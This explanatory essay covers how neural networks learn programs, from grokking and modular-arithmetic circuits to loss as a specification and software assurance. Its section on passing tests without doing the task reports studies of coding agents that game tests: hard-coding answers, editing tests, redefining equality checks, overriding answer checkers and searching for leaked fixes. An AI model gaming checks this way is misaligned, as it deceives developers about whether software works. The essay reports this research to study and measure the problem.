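Nanda and colleagues then measured, throughout the training run, the loss when they kept only the five frequencies and the training loss when they removed them. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its examples and made no use of the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses barely moved, but removing the frequencies raised the training loss more and more, because the algorithm was growing alongside the stored answers. Test performance jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the stored answers faded. Someone who watched only the usual losses would have missed this change in the learned program for about 8,000 passes.

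The researchers attribute the change to *weight decay*, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but the rotation method does so with smaller weights. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other method that discourages overfitting.

However, the famous run by Power and colleagues had no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only possible cause. They normally computed each training step from a random batch of examples, while Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set for every step. Power and colleagues found that this randomness helps networks generalise, which may explain the difference.

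The delay in grokking occurs only under fairly particular conditions. With enough training data it disappears, and the training and test losses fall together. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker there and needed a slightly unusual set-up. The end result, a compact method in place of a lookup table, might hold more widely.

### The program-synthesis hypothesis

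In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), a LessWrong essay, Zach Furman argues that this result is typical. Furman hypothesizes that deep learning works because it is a tractable search for simple programs that explain the data. A program here means a solution built from simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. Furman says many researchers already hold this idea but seldom write it down.

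The model for such a search is *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It weights every program that could have produced the data by 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so a program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. No computer can carry this out exactly, and even approximate versions take exponential time. Furman hypothesizes that gradient descent somehow reaches similar solutions with a reasonable amount of computation, although no term in the loss measures program length.

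A commenter with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory objected to the name "program synthesis", which already refers to an established field where researchers generate programs from specifications or examples, often with logic solvers. The commenter suggested *program induction* instead. Furman replied that "induction" implies predicting sequences, and that "synthesis" better conveys the idea of building up a program rather than searching through a list of programs. But as the commenter pointed out, searching through a list is a standard synthesis technique. The commenter seems to be right about the word, though the hypothesis doesn't depend on it.

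The same commenter asked whether the essay's point was only that programs are fancy curves, since fitting a program to data and fitting a curve to data both find a function. Furman answered that this is true but trivial, and that the surprising claim is the converse, that a method that looks like generic curve fitting behaves like a search through programs that favours simple ones. Fitting a polynomial doesn't behave this way, because choosing polynomials fixes the form of the answer in advance. By the end of the exchange, the commenter was mainly surprised that anyone doubted the claim.

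Another commenter observed that a network already is a program, and that all networks with the same architecture have the same length, so training can hardly favor short ones. Furman replied that the relevant length is that of the "effective program", the learned program that the weights carry out. It can be much shorter than the list of weights if many units are idle or redundant. Talking only about simple functions is not enough either, because two sets of weights that compute the same function can respond differently to further training.

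### Circuits, random labels and depth

Furman's most direct evidence is the circuits that researchers have found inside networks. In the image classifier InceptionV1, Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) found a car detector that combines detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, which combine detectors for simpler shapes. Other parts of the network reuse many of the same pieces, much as programs reuse subroutines. InceptionV1 classifies ordinary photographs, so the finding isn't limited to networks that do toy arithmetic.

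But Furman concedes that clean, complete results like the one for modular addition are very rare. The essay's explanation is that researchers often look at the wrong level, as if trying to understand a video game by probing individual transistors.

Networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the apparent mess came from the method of analysis. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable number. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2⁵, which equals 2. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the analysis shows that the network uses only a few frequencies and adds on a circle. But any apparent mess could be blamed on the method of analysis, so this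 explanation is convincing only where someone has found a method that reveals a simpler algorithm.

Furman also relies on an experiment from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on correctly labelled photographs and then trained the same architecture on photographs with random labels. The classifier fitted both sets almost perfectly but generalised only from the correct labels. The architecture had the same capacity to memorise in both cases, so capacity can't explain the difference. In Furman's account, a short program can produce the correct labels but not the random ones. However, a preference for almost any regularity, such as giving similar images similar labels, would lead to the same result. The experiment shows that training is biased towards some solutions, but not whether that bias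 has anything to do with programs.

*Depth separation* theorems provide a different kind of support by showing what a network gains from computing in steps. For example, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it repeatedly to its own output produces two peaks, then four, then eight. A network with 20 layers of two units each can apply it 20 times, producing over half a million peaks. A network with only one hidden layer would need more than a million units, because each unit can add at most one bend to the graph. Deep networks can therefore represent functions that are built up in steps with relatively few units. Furman argues that real tasks must be largely of this kind, since networks of practical size could not represent arbitrary functions of a million pixels. These theorems do not establish whether training will find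 such compact solutions.

### Short programs and short descriptions

*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) proves a link between short programs and generalisation. It defines a small programming language with variables, loops, conditions and basic arithmetic, and shows how to convert any program in it into a ReLU network that gives the same outputs for inputs up to a chosen size. The network may be large, but its weights repeat so much that a short description can specify them. For a program with L statements and V variables whose values never exceed B, the description's length is at most on the order of L³V² ln B.

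Now suppose that such a program labels n random examples. By the theorem, among the networks that fit these examples without error, the one with the shortest description will, on average, be wrong on a fraction of new inputs that is at most on the order of L³V² ln B / n. For instance, a program with a handful of statements can test whether a number is prime. So for numbers up to N, a network chosen this way has an average error at most proportional to ln N / n, even though it is given only labelled examples and no definition of a prime.

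The proof works because there are few short descriptions, fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of up to 100 bits. The chance that a network that is wrong on 1% of inputs fits 10,000 random examples is only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Multiplying the two gives a chance of less than one in a trillion that any network this inaccurate with a description this short fits all the examples.

A search for simple programs would generalise, but gradient descent does not search for the shortest description. Weight decay favours small weights, which is a different kind of simplicity. For example, the trained Breakout network's many small weights are probably harder to describe briefly than the few large weights that a language model wrote directly.

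### Clocks and pizzas

If training searches for the simplest program, separate runs on the same task should find similar programs. Furman points out that a simple linear map can often convert the activations of one separately trained network into those of another, even when their architectures differ. Csordás and colleagues found such maps between Qwen models of different sizes. But networks with similar activations do not necessarily implement the same program, as further work on modular addition shows.

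Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. A network with standard attention used the rotation method, which they call the *clock*, while one with constant attention proportions used another algorithm, the *pizza*. Both networks place the numbers on circles. The pizza network then takes the point halfway between its two inputs and finds which slice of the disc contains it. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 3 and 3 all have midpoints on the line from the centre to 3, and the slices around that line stand for a sum of 6.

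Averaging avoids the multiplication that a clock needs, but it causes a problem when the inputs are nearly opposite. Their midpoint lies close to the centre, where all the slices meet. In the formula, the pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. With k = 1 this gives:

| Sum modulo 5 | Clock: right answer / best wrong answer | Pizza: right answer / best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
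| 2 + 2 = 4 | 1.00 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.31 |
| 3 + 4 = 2 | 1.00 / 0.31 | 0.81 / 0.25 |
| 1 + 3 = 4 | 1.00 / 0.31 | 0.31 / 0.10 |

On the 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 average to the centre, so a pizza network cannot recover their sum from a single circle. Networks make up for this by using several circles, each weak on different pairs. When restricted to one circle, the pizza network answered 32.8% of problems correctly. With three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly, while the clock network answered 100%. The pizza formula also explained 99% of the variation in the scores from an isolated circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

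All the networks learned from the same fixed table, but small changes to a network's width, attention strength or starting weights could switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used more complicated methods.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several whole numbers below 91 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

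A prime such as 113 cannot be split into factors, but each frequency approximates such a split. With k = 14, numbers that are 8 apart look almost the same, so this frequency narrows the answer to the correct value c and neighbours such as c − 8 and c + 8. Other frequencies leave different neighbours, and only c fits every frequency well. Clocks and pizzas are two ways to implement this method, just as the same search algorithm can store its data in a linked list or a queue.

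McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies are enough modulo 113 to give at least an even chance that the correct answer outscores every other by a tenth of the maximum score. A modulus of a million would need twelve. Trained networks followed this logarithmic pattern, except that those with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned every possible frequency. Architecture therefore affects the length of the learned program. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), which covers only modular addition, supports the unified view by showing that the pizza's disc is a flattened version of a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with one angle for each input.

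Whether two runs found the same program therefore depends on how much detail the comparison includes. The details matter for predicting where a network will fail. A pizza network that lost some of its circles would fail first on nearly opposite inputs, a weakness that clock networks don't have.

Researchers can also disagree about what a given network is doing. According to McCracken and colleagues, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks learn a single general algorithm for both modular addition and combining permutations, but another team then examined permutation networks trained in the same way and found a different algorithm.

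### Comparing programs without describing them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) avoids some of this disagreement by testing whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task. They check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is close to 1 if there is no consistent difference and 0 if each network always resembles its own variants more.

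The researchers first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they had written themselves. Each transformer checked whether a list contained every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting algorithms scored 0.01 against counting algorithms.

They then compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. So models of very different sizes can converge on one mechanism if they come from the same family, but the two families solve the problem differently. Someone still has to find the relevant circuit before using the method, because it requires knowing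 which parts are safe to alter.

### Arithmetic by heuristics

Language models also learn ordinary addition, but not from a clean table of sums. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) examined how several models answer short arithmetic prompts and traced the answers to a sparse set of neurons. Each neuron recognises a pattern in the numbers, such as an operand within a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that fit. An unordered combination of these rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics", explained most of the models' accuracy and was already the main source of correct answers early in training.

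Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reached a more algorithmic conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines circles with a line that tracks size. They argue that the models add by a version of the clock algorithm. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model gets 95 by combining one pathway that estimates the size of the sum with another that works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5.

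These accounts may be more similar than they sound. One neuron responds to sums in a certain range and another to sums ending in 5. Each leaves a set of candidates, and the answer is where the sets overlap, as in the algorithm that McCracken and colleagues describe. The accounts differ in how regular the rules are. Five frequencies that treat all numbers alike make a short program that covers the whole table, while many separate rules are harder to describe and can fail on inputs that no rule covers. So far, the evidence from language models suggests something between a lookup table and a textbook algorithm, which is weaker than Furman's hypothesis.

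### Short programs that training misses

Training can fail to find a simple program even when one exists, which counts against describing it as a search for simple programs. Power and colleagues trained a network on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, a rule that fits on one line. The network memorised its examples but did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of all pairs of x and y. The same architecture did learn a rule with two branches, which divides x by y if y is odd and subtracts y from x otherwise.

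Comments on Furman's essay discuss a clearer example, *parity*. The task is to tell whether an odd number of five particular bits in a 100-bit input are 1. The program is easy to write once the five bits are known, but there are about 75 million possible sets of five. A network can learn which k of n bits matter, but it needs roughly nᵏ steps. Furman adds the example of pseudorandom functions, which short programs can compute but no learner can find in a practical time if standard cryptography is secure.

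A defender could reply that "simple" depends on the language. Any program is short in a language that has a single command for it, and a cubic polynomial modulo 97 may be long in the language of ReLU and attention. This is fair, but until someone specifies the language, we can't use the hypothesis to predict which tasks a network will learn. Another commenter noted that architecture and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) both affect how well networks generalise, which suggests that a universal preference for short programs would not be enough for them to generalise well.

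### Discrete programs in continuous weights

Furman admits two large gaps in the hypothesis. One is that programs are discrete while weights vary continuously. In the network for the larger of two numbers, the last line was `h1 + h2 - h3`. If that line becomes `h1 + h2 - s*h3` and s rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the output for the input (−4, −1) is −s, which moves smoothly from 0 to the correct answer, −1. The program doesn't use h3 when s is 0, and there is no natural point at which it gains that step as s rises. Claiming that training finds programs requires a way to identify which program a given set of weights contains, and nobody has a general one.

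Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the network's current weights, so it is also unclear how it could be biased toward short programs, or find them faster than any known method for searching through programs directly.

Furman proposes starting with *singular learning theory* for both, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. It studies *degenerate* weights, which can change in some direction without affecting what the network computes, at least to a first approximation. When s is 0 in the example, the weights that feed h3 can take any value without changing the output. The network then behaves like a smaller one, which hints at how a discrete structure could exist within continuous weights.

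Degenerate solutions also take up more room. Suppose the loss rises as w² near one solution and as w⁴ near another, where w is the distance from the best weight. To keep the loss below 0.0001, w must be less than 0.01 for the first solution but only less than 0.1 for the second. The theory measures this room with the *local learning coefficient*, λ. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a lower λ means more room. λ is ½ for the first solution and ¼ for the second.

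A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, given the data. If two solutions fit n examples equally well, it favours the one with the lower λ by a factor of about n raised to the difference between their λ values, so the preference grows with the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1, the factor is about 10,000. Such a learner would favour solutions that leave many weights free, even if nobody added a preference for simplicity to the loss.

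Unlike a Bayesian learner, however, gradient descent follows a single path, and Furman acknowledges that the two can behave differently. A Bayesian learner could find the parity rule or a pseudorandom function from relatively few examples, because some setting of the weights implements it. Gradient descent has difficulty finding these programs because partial versions of them hardly lower the loss, which leaves little slope to follow. Furman notes that degenerate directions also affect gradient descent, because the slope along them is zero or close to it, which makes degenerate regions hard to leave.

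Furman tentatively suggests, as an answer to the search problem, that related programs lie near each other in the space of weights, with simpler ones on the way to more complex ones. Training could then build a program in stages instead of finding it all at once. This would explain why a network can struggle with parity and yet learn the rotation method, which grew gradually over thousands of passes in the experiment by Nanda and colleagues. A program's length would also matter less than whether each stage of building it lowers the loss.

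## What does a low loss say about the learned program?

Training keeps the changes that lower the loss, and developers use the loss on new examples to judge the result. The loss is therefore the closest thing training has to a specification, an explicit statement of what a system must and must not do. It also serves as an acceptance test, the check a customer makes before taking delivery. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) describes learning as convergence to a program whose instructions are the inner layers, and calls software assurance a special case of the loss function. Whether that is right depends on how much a low average loss can guarantee about the program's behavior.

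### An average over examples

Write ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss of a network f on an input x whose desired output is y. With n examples, training tries to lower

(ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)) / n.

For a language model, y is the actual next token and ℓ is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The unit of ℓ is the *nat*. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a loss of 10 nats means the model gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

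The loss is an average over only the inputs in the dataset, while an engineer's specification can cover inputs that nobody has collected. The loss also has no obvious passing mark, because text is partly unpredictable. Even the best possible language model would have a loss above zero, and nobody knows exactly how far above.

Developers hold back some examples from training as a *validation set*. They usually keep the weights from the point where the loss on this set was lowest, a practice called early stopping. They also use the set to choose between runs. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024), for example, reports the accuracy of the network with the lowest validation loss out of ten runs of each set-up. These rules can discard a better program. In the grokking experiment by Nanda and colleagues, a developer who stopped after 1,000 passes without improvement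 would have kept a lookup table instead of the rotation algorithm.

Developers often use a threshold, such as 95% accuracy on a separate test set or benchmark, to decide whether to release a network. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe passing such a test as providing a contract about the network's aggregate performance on future data from the same source. The contract does not cover individual inputs or data from other sources.

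Loss may soon have a larger role in such decisions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, or equivalently by loss, and use the comparison to inform shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. But a weakness of the measure is that models with the same loss can differ in capability. According to figures from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The proposed measure applies to a model after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text, and the difference in capability between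 these two models arose later.

### Carrying a condition backward

The resemblance between a loss and a specification has a mathematical basis. Program logic describes code C by a *Hoare triple*, {P} C {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Given Q, one can work backward through the code to find the *weakest precondition*, which *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025) defines as the most general condition that guarantees Q.

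Suppose a program has two lines, `tax = 0.2 * price` and `total = price + tax`, and the total must be 120. We can move a condition back past a line by replacing the variable on the left of that line with the expression on the right. The same substitution works for a loss, in this case half the squared difference between the total and 120.

| Point in the code | Required condition | Loss |
|---|---|---|
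| After both lines | total = 120 | ½(total − 120)² |
| Between the lines | price + tax = 120 | ½(price + tax − 120)² |
| Before both lines | 1.2 × price = 120 | ½(1.2 × price − 120)² |

The last row gives the answer in terms of the input alone. The condition holds only for a price of 100, which is also the only price with zero loss.

Jacobs and Sprunger prove that neural networks follow this pattern. In the forward direction, a layer transforms one vector into the next, as a program statement transforms the values of variables. In the backward direction, a loss L on the layer's output becomes the loss L(layer(x)) on its input x. Scoring the output with L therefore gives the same number as scoring the input with the transformed loss, and this holds for any number of layers.

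Backpropagation computes the slope of this loss, working backward from the output. At a price of 101, the total is 121.2 and the loss is 0.72. The slope with respect to the total is 1.2. The price affects the total both directly and through the tax, so the slope with respect to the price is 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Training updates a layer's weights by combining the layer's input vector from the forward pass with the slope that reaches the layer on the backward pass. In the two-layer example by Jacobs and Sprunger, the first output is far above its target of 0.01 and the second is below its target of 0.99. One step lowers one of the first output's weights from 0.4 to 0.359 and raises one of the second output's weights from 0.5 to 0.511.

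The parallel between a loss and a Hoare triple breaks down when a condition is violated. A price of 101 violates the required condition but adds only 0.72 to the loss, and good results on other inputs can offset that. A network that improves by 0.001 nats on each of a million inputs can do 900 nats worse on one other input and still have a lower total loss. Good results can't offset a violation of a Hoare triple, because the triple covers every starting state that satisfies P.

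Networks' layered structure does not cause this weakness. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (2024) describes a method for carrying true-or-false conditions backward from a network's last layer to its first. One could also define a loss that is 0 when a condition holds and 1 when it fails. An average loss of exactly zero would mean that the condition held on every tested input, and in that sense assurance is a special case of a loss. But this loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. Developers instead train with smoother losses, which permit trade-offs.

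### One input in a million

Suppose that one input in a million belongs to a type that the network handles very badly, with a loss 10 nats higher than on other inputs. This type adds 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 nats to the average loss. If a developer measures the loss on a million test items and the losses have a standard deviation of 1 nat, the sampling error is 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001 nats, a hundred times larger than the effect of the failure. Reducing the sampling error to the size of the effect would take ten billion items. A million-item test also has a 37% chance of containing no input of this type.

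Comparing two networks on the same items removes much of the noise, since an item that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. But if the networks differ only on the rare type, the comparison depends on perhaps one item in the test.

A service that handles 100 million inputs a day would encounter this type of input about 100 times daily. How serious a failure is depends on what goes wrong, but the loss measures only the probability the model assigned to the right answer. An unusual spelling of a surname and the right dose in a prescription could each have a loss of 10 nats, even though a wrong dose can do much more harm.

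### Equal scores from different programs

Even common failures can go unnoticed, because test data often lack the inputs that would reveal them. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many networks that score about equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other inputs. The lookup table and the algorithm that fit the same training pairs are an extreme case, though we can distinguish those two by testing them on held-out pairs.

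In a standard model of an epidemic, different parameter values can fit the same early data but predict very different outcomes. The model has two unknowns: the daily transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.1 when β = 1.1 and D = 1, and also when β = 0.2 and D = 10, so both pairs of values fit the early case counts equally well. But the model predicts that infections peak at about 0.4% of the population with the first pair and 15% with the second.

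The researchers then trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random numbers used during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger collection of images. They tested both groups on ordinary photographs, distorted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of images of objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

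| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of how it would rank on distorted ones. Even on ordinary photographs, two copies with nearly identical accuracy gave different answers for 16% of the images.

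Applications showed the same problem. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Language models that rated the similarity of sentences had test scores between 0.87 and 0.90, but their gender associations for jobs had correlations with US employment statistics that ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. These models date from 2020 or earlier, but the reasoning does not depend on their age, because a developer who selects only by held-out score cannot choose between programs that score the same.

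### Shortcuts and wrong goals

A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training data for the wrong reason. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous. The ink may have carried information that was not visible in the lesion itself. If so, a network that ignored the ink would have had a higher loss, so minimizing the loss favored the shortcut. This is worse than underspecification, where a better program with the same loss exists.

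The same thing can happen to the goal of a reinforcement learning agent, which is trained to raise a reward instead of lowering a loss. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents learned CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and often missed the coin. They had learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in training as going to the coin.

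Success rates can obscure this, because an agent heading right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the researchers thought it plausible that the small advantage came only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

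Developers now train language models to write software by rewarding code that passes automated tests. The tests are a more explicit specification than a loss on text, but a model can pass them without doing what the developer wanted, which is called *reward hacking*. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents often hard-code answers to the tests or tamper with them.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between passing tests and meeting a specification. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel, each with a written specification and visible tests for individual features. Hidden tests combined those features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might need both in one query. The agents passed nearly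 all the visible tests, but with Claude Code the pass rate on hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Across runs, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. In one case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too broad. An agent that implements each feature honestly but connects them badly would also produce a gap, and weaker models had larger gaps. Either way, the visible score was a poor guide to whether the software worked.

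*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by making tests contradict the specification. In one task the correct answer was 2, but the altered test required 3. The researchers told the models to follow the specification, so a model could pass only by violating it. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, passed 76% of the tasks that involved repairing real software projects, but only 2.9% of the short programming problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test, or redefined the equality check so that it always succeeded.

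Training can strengthen a model's tendency to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several small models in a number game where they could cheat by overriding the program that checked their answers. It then tested them on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate of reward hacking rose from 4% before the training to 41% afterwards. On these problems the models cheated by hard-coding answers to visible tests instead of overriding the checker, which suggests that they had learned something more general than a single exploit.

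More capable models do not necessarily hack more. *EvilGenie* (2025) found lower rates in newer Anthropic reasoning models, but could not rule out that the behaviour had moved to harder tasks. Later evidence fits that possibility. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly all of them still tried to find it, mostly on the hardest problems, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix.

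### How far better objectives help

All these failures involve a particular dataset, test suite or average, and choosing better ones can help. Broader data can work very well. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), CoinRun agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level later collected coins placed anywhere. Using bigger models with more data also helps. BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on distorted images, but its copies varied more than ResNet-50's on images with changed contrast, so more data did not remove every difference between them. Someone also has to know what to vary, and the fix for CoinRun is obvious once a person has noticed that the coin is always in the same place.

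D'Amour and colleagues recommend writing down the behaviour an application requires and testing for it directly with *stress tests*. A developer might compare accuracy between groups of patients, add realistic distortions to the inputs, or change one detail that should not affect the answer. Their results suggest that requiring such behaviour need not lower ordinary accuracy, because if many programs have the same loss, some of them may also behave as required.

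Changing a model's situation can also reduce reward hacking without changing its weights. On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, although another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated in 33% of cases. On the repair tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases despite strict instructions. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also reduced performance on the normal tasks. Training does change the weights, but Qi, Wright and colleagues say in *training a misaligned reward seeker* that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate during large amounts of reinforcement learning.

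*Adversarial training* searches a permitted range of changes to each example, such as small adjustments to every pixel, for the version with the highest loss, then trains the network on that version. *COBALT* (2026) studies models that break correct code to pass incorrect test cases. Training on deliberately corrupted data reduced this behaviour but left a considerable amount of it.

A *worst-case objective* replaces the mean loss over all inputs with the highest mean loss among several groups of inputs. If ordinary inputs have a loss of 0.5 nats and the one-in-a-million type has a loss of 10, the overall mean is about 0.50001 but the worst-group loss is 10. Gradient descent would then lower the loss on the rare type until it was no longer the highest. This comes closer to a condition that must always hold, but each group's loss is still an average, which can stay low despite a rarer failure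 within the group. Developers must also identify the rare group in advance and find enough examples of it, since a network can bring the loss on a handful of examples close to zero by memorising them.

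## What would software assurance demand of a learned program?

A developer who trains against the worst group of inputs has to know which group that is. Engineers who build aircraft controls or reactor shutdown systems likewise list the ways the system could hurt someone before they write any code. *Software assurance* starts from this list and uses evidence and argument to justify the claim that software will fail no more often than a stated rate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, welcome recent work on making AI more reliable, but they think most of it falls short of assurance because it gives no justified limit on how often the system will fail.

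### From hazards to code

One *hazard* of a driverless truck in a warehouse is that it hits somebody. Engineers turn this into a *requirement*, which describes an effect in the world, in this case that the truck must stop before it reaches a person. A *specification* then describes how the system will achieve this, such as by applying the brakes within 0.2 seconds when a person is within 8 metres. At 5 metres per second, the truck travels 1 metre in that time and, if the brakes slow it by 2.5 metres per second every second, another 5 metres before it stops. The code implements the specification.

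Engineers often look for hazards by applying a list of guide words to a system's outputs, asking what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may need new guide words, such as "is a lie" or "is biased". Removing one hazard can create another, as hard braking might throw the truck's load onto someone, so the engineers revise the requirements and repeat the analysis. They must then show that the requirements deal with every hazard they have found, a step called validation. Three further checks follow.

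| Check | What engineers must show | A mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The specification meets the requirements, under stated assumptions | On a wet floor the brakes are half as strong, and the truck needs 11 metres to stop |
| Correctness | The code does what the specification says | A typing error changes 8 metres to 0.8 |
| Innocuity | Anything in the code that no requirement called for is harmless | A spare function in a software library can release the brakes |

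Engineers present the result as an *assurance case*, or a *safety case* when the subject is safety. They break a main claim, such as "the truck will not hit anyone", into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The evidence might be a brake test or a code review. Engineers also give an argument for why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

Much of this process does not depend on how the software works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify its software against its safety requirements. The mistakes came earlier, when engineers overlooked a hazard or wrote the wrong requirement. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single sensor failing. A team that uses a neural network can also identify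 hazards and write requirements. Researchers who applied one method of hazard analysis to a learned system for monitoring drug prescriptions found hazards that nobody had recognised.

The early work of identifying hazards requires knowing where the software will be used. The US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of one of these, because the same code can be safe in one aircraft and dangerous in another. The developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to answer emails or to advise a nurse. The customer therefore has to identify the hazards, usually knowing little about how the model was made.

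### What a trained network can supply

Suppose the truck uses a trained network to find people in camera images. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives identifying humans within an image as a typical requirement for such a component. This requirement doesn't give engineers a rule about pixels, so the training data takes the place of the specification. If engineers could state the right output for every image, they could probably write the function without AI.

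Checking intent then means checking whether the labelled images represent what the requirement means. Engineers can provide useful evidence by recording where the images came from, listing the clothing, postures and lighting that the truck will encounter, and counting the examples of each. Any specification can omit a case, but an explicit one is easier to question than a hundred thousand photographs. A reviewer who reads "a person within 8 metres" may ask whether that includes someone crouching behind a box.

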